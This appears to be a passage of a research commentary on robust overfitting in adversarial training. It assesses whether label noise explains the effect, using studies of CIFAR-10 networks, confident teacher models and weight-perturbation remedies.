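Chengyu Dong and colleagues suggest that remedies such as extra data, flatter solutions and weight averaging are likely to suppress label noise too. But perturbing the weights to find flatter solutions doesn't change the assigned labels, so it can't remove their mismatch with the true ones and can at most stop the network from fitting the noise. If every successful remedy counted as suppressing label noise, no remedy could be evidence against the claim that label noise causes robust overfitting.

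A better defence of the label account is that extra data can correct overconfidence without changing any label. In the earlier example, the labelled class is right for only 55% of similar attacked images. Training on one such image pushes the network towards certainty, but training on many with mixed labels makes 0.55 the best probability to predict, unless the network memorizes each image. On this view, a one-hot label does damage only when there are too few similar images to balance it. This saves the label account, but it makes the shortage of data as much a cause as the labels.

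This defence implies that a network trained on plenty of data should make uncertain predictions on the hard images. The confident teacher network that Hongsin Lee and Chung used appears to be a counterexample. Gowal and colleagues trained it with 100 million extra images, and its predictions on attacked versions of hard CIFAR-10 training images are almost completely certain. Its robust test accuracy is still 66.1%, so high confidence on these images doesn't prevent a network from being robust.

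Hongsin Lee and Chung explain this by assuming that a larger network can use robust features that a ResNet-18 can't represent, so its confidence is justified, while a ResNet-18 can match that confidence only by memorizing noise. But the large network may also have memorized the hard images in its training set, with little harm to its performance elsewhere. Retraining it without these images would help distinguish the two possibilities. If it still classified them correctly under attack, it must have learned features that they share with other images. If it failed, the original network had memorized them, and the link between memorizing hard images and losing robustness would be much weaker for large networks with plenty of data.

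For remedies that change the weights, the corresponding test is to measure confidence on the training images. The weight-shifting method of Yu and colleagues kept average training confidence at about 0.4, which suggests that such a remedy can prevent confident fitting even though the labels stay one-hot.
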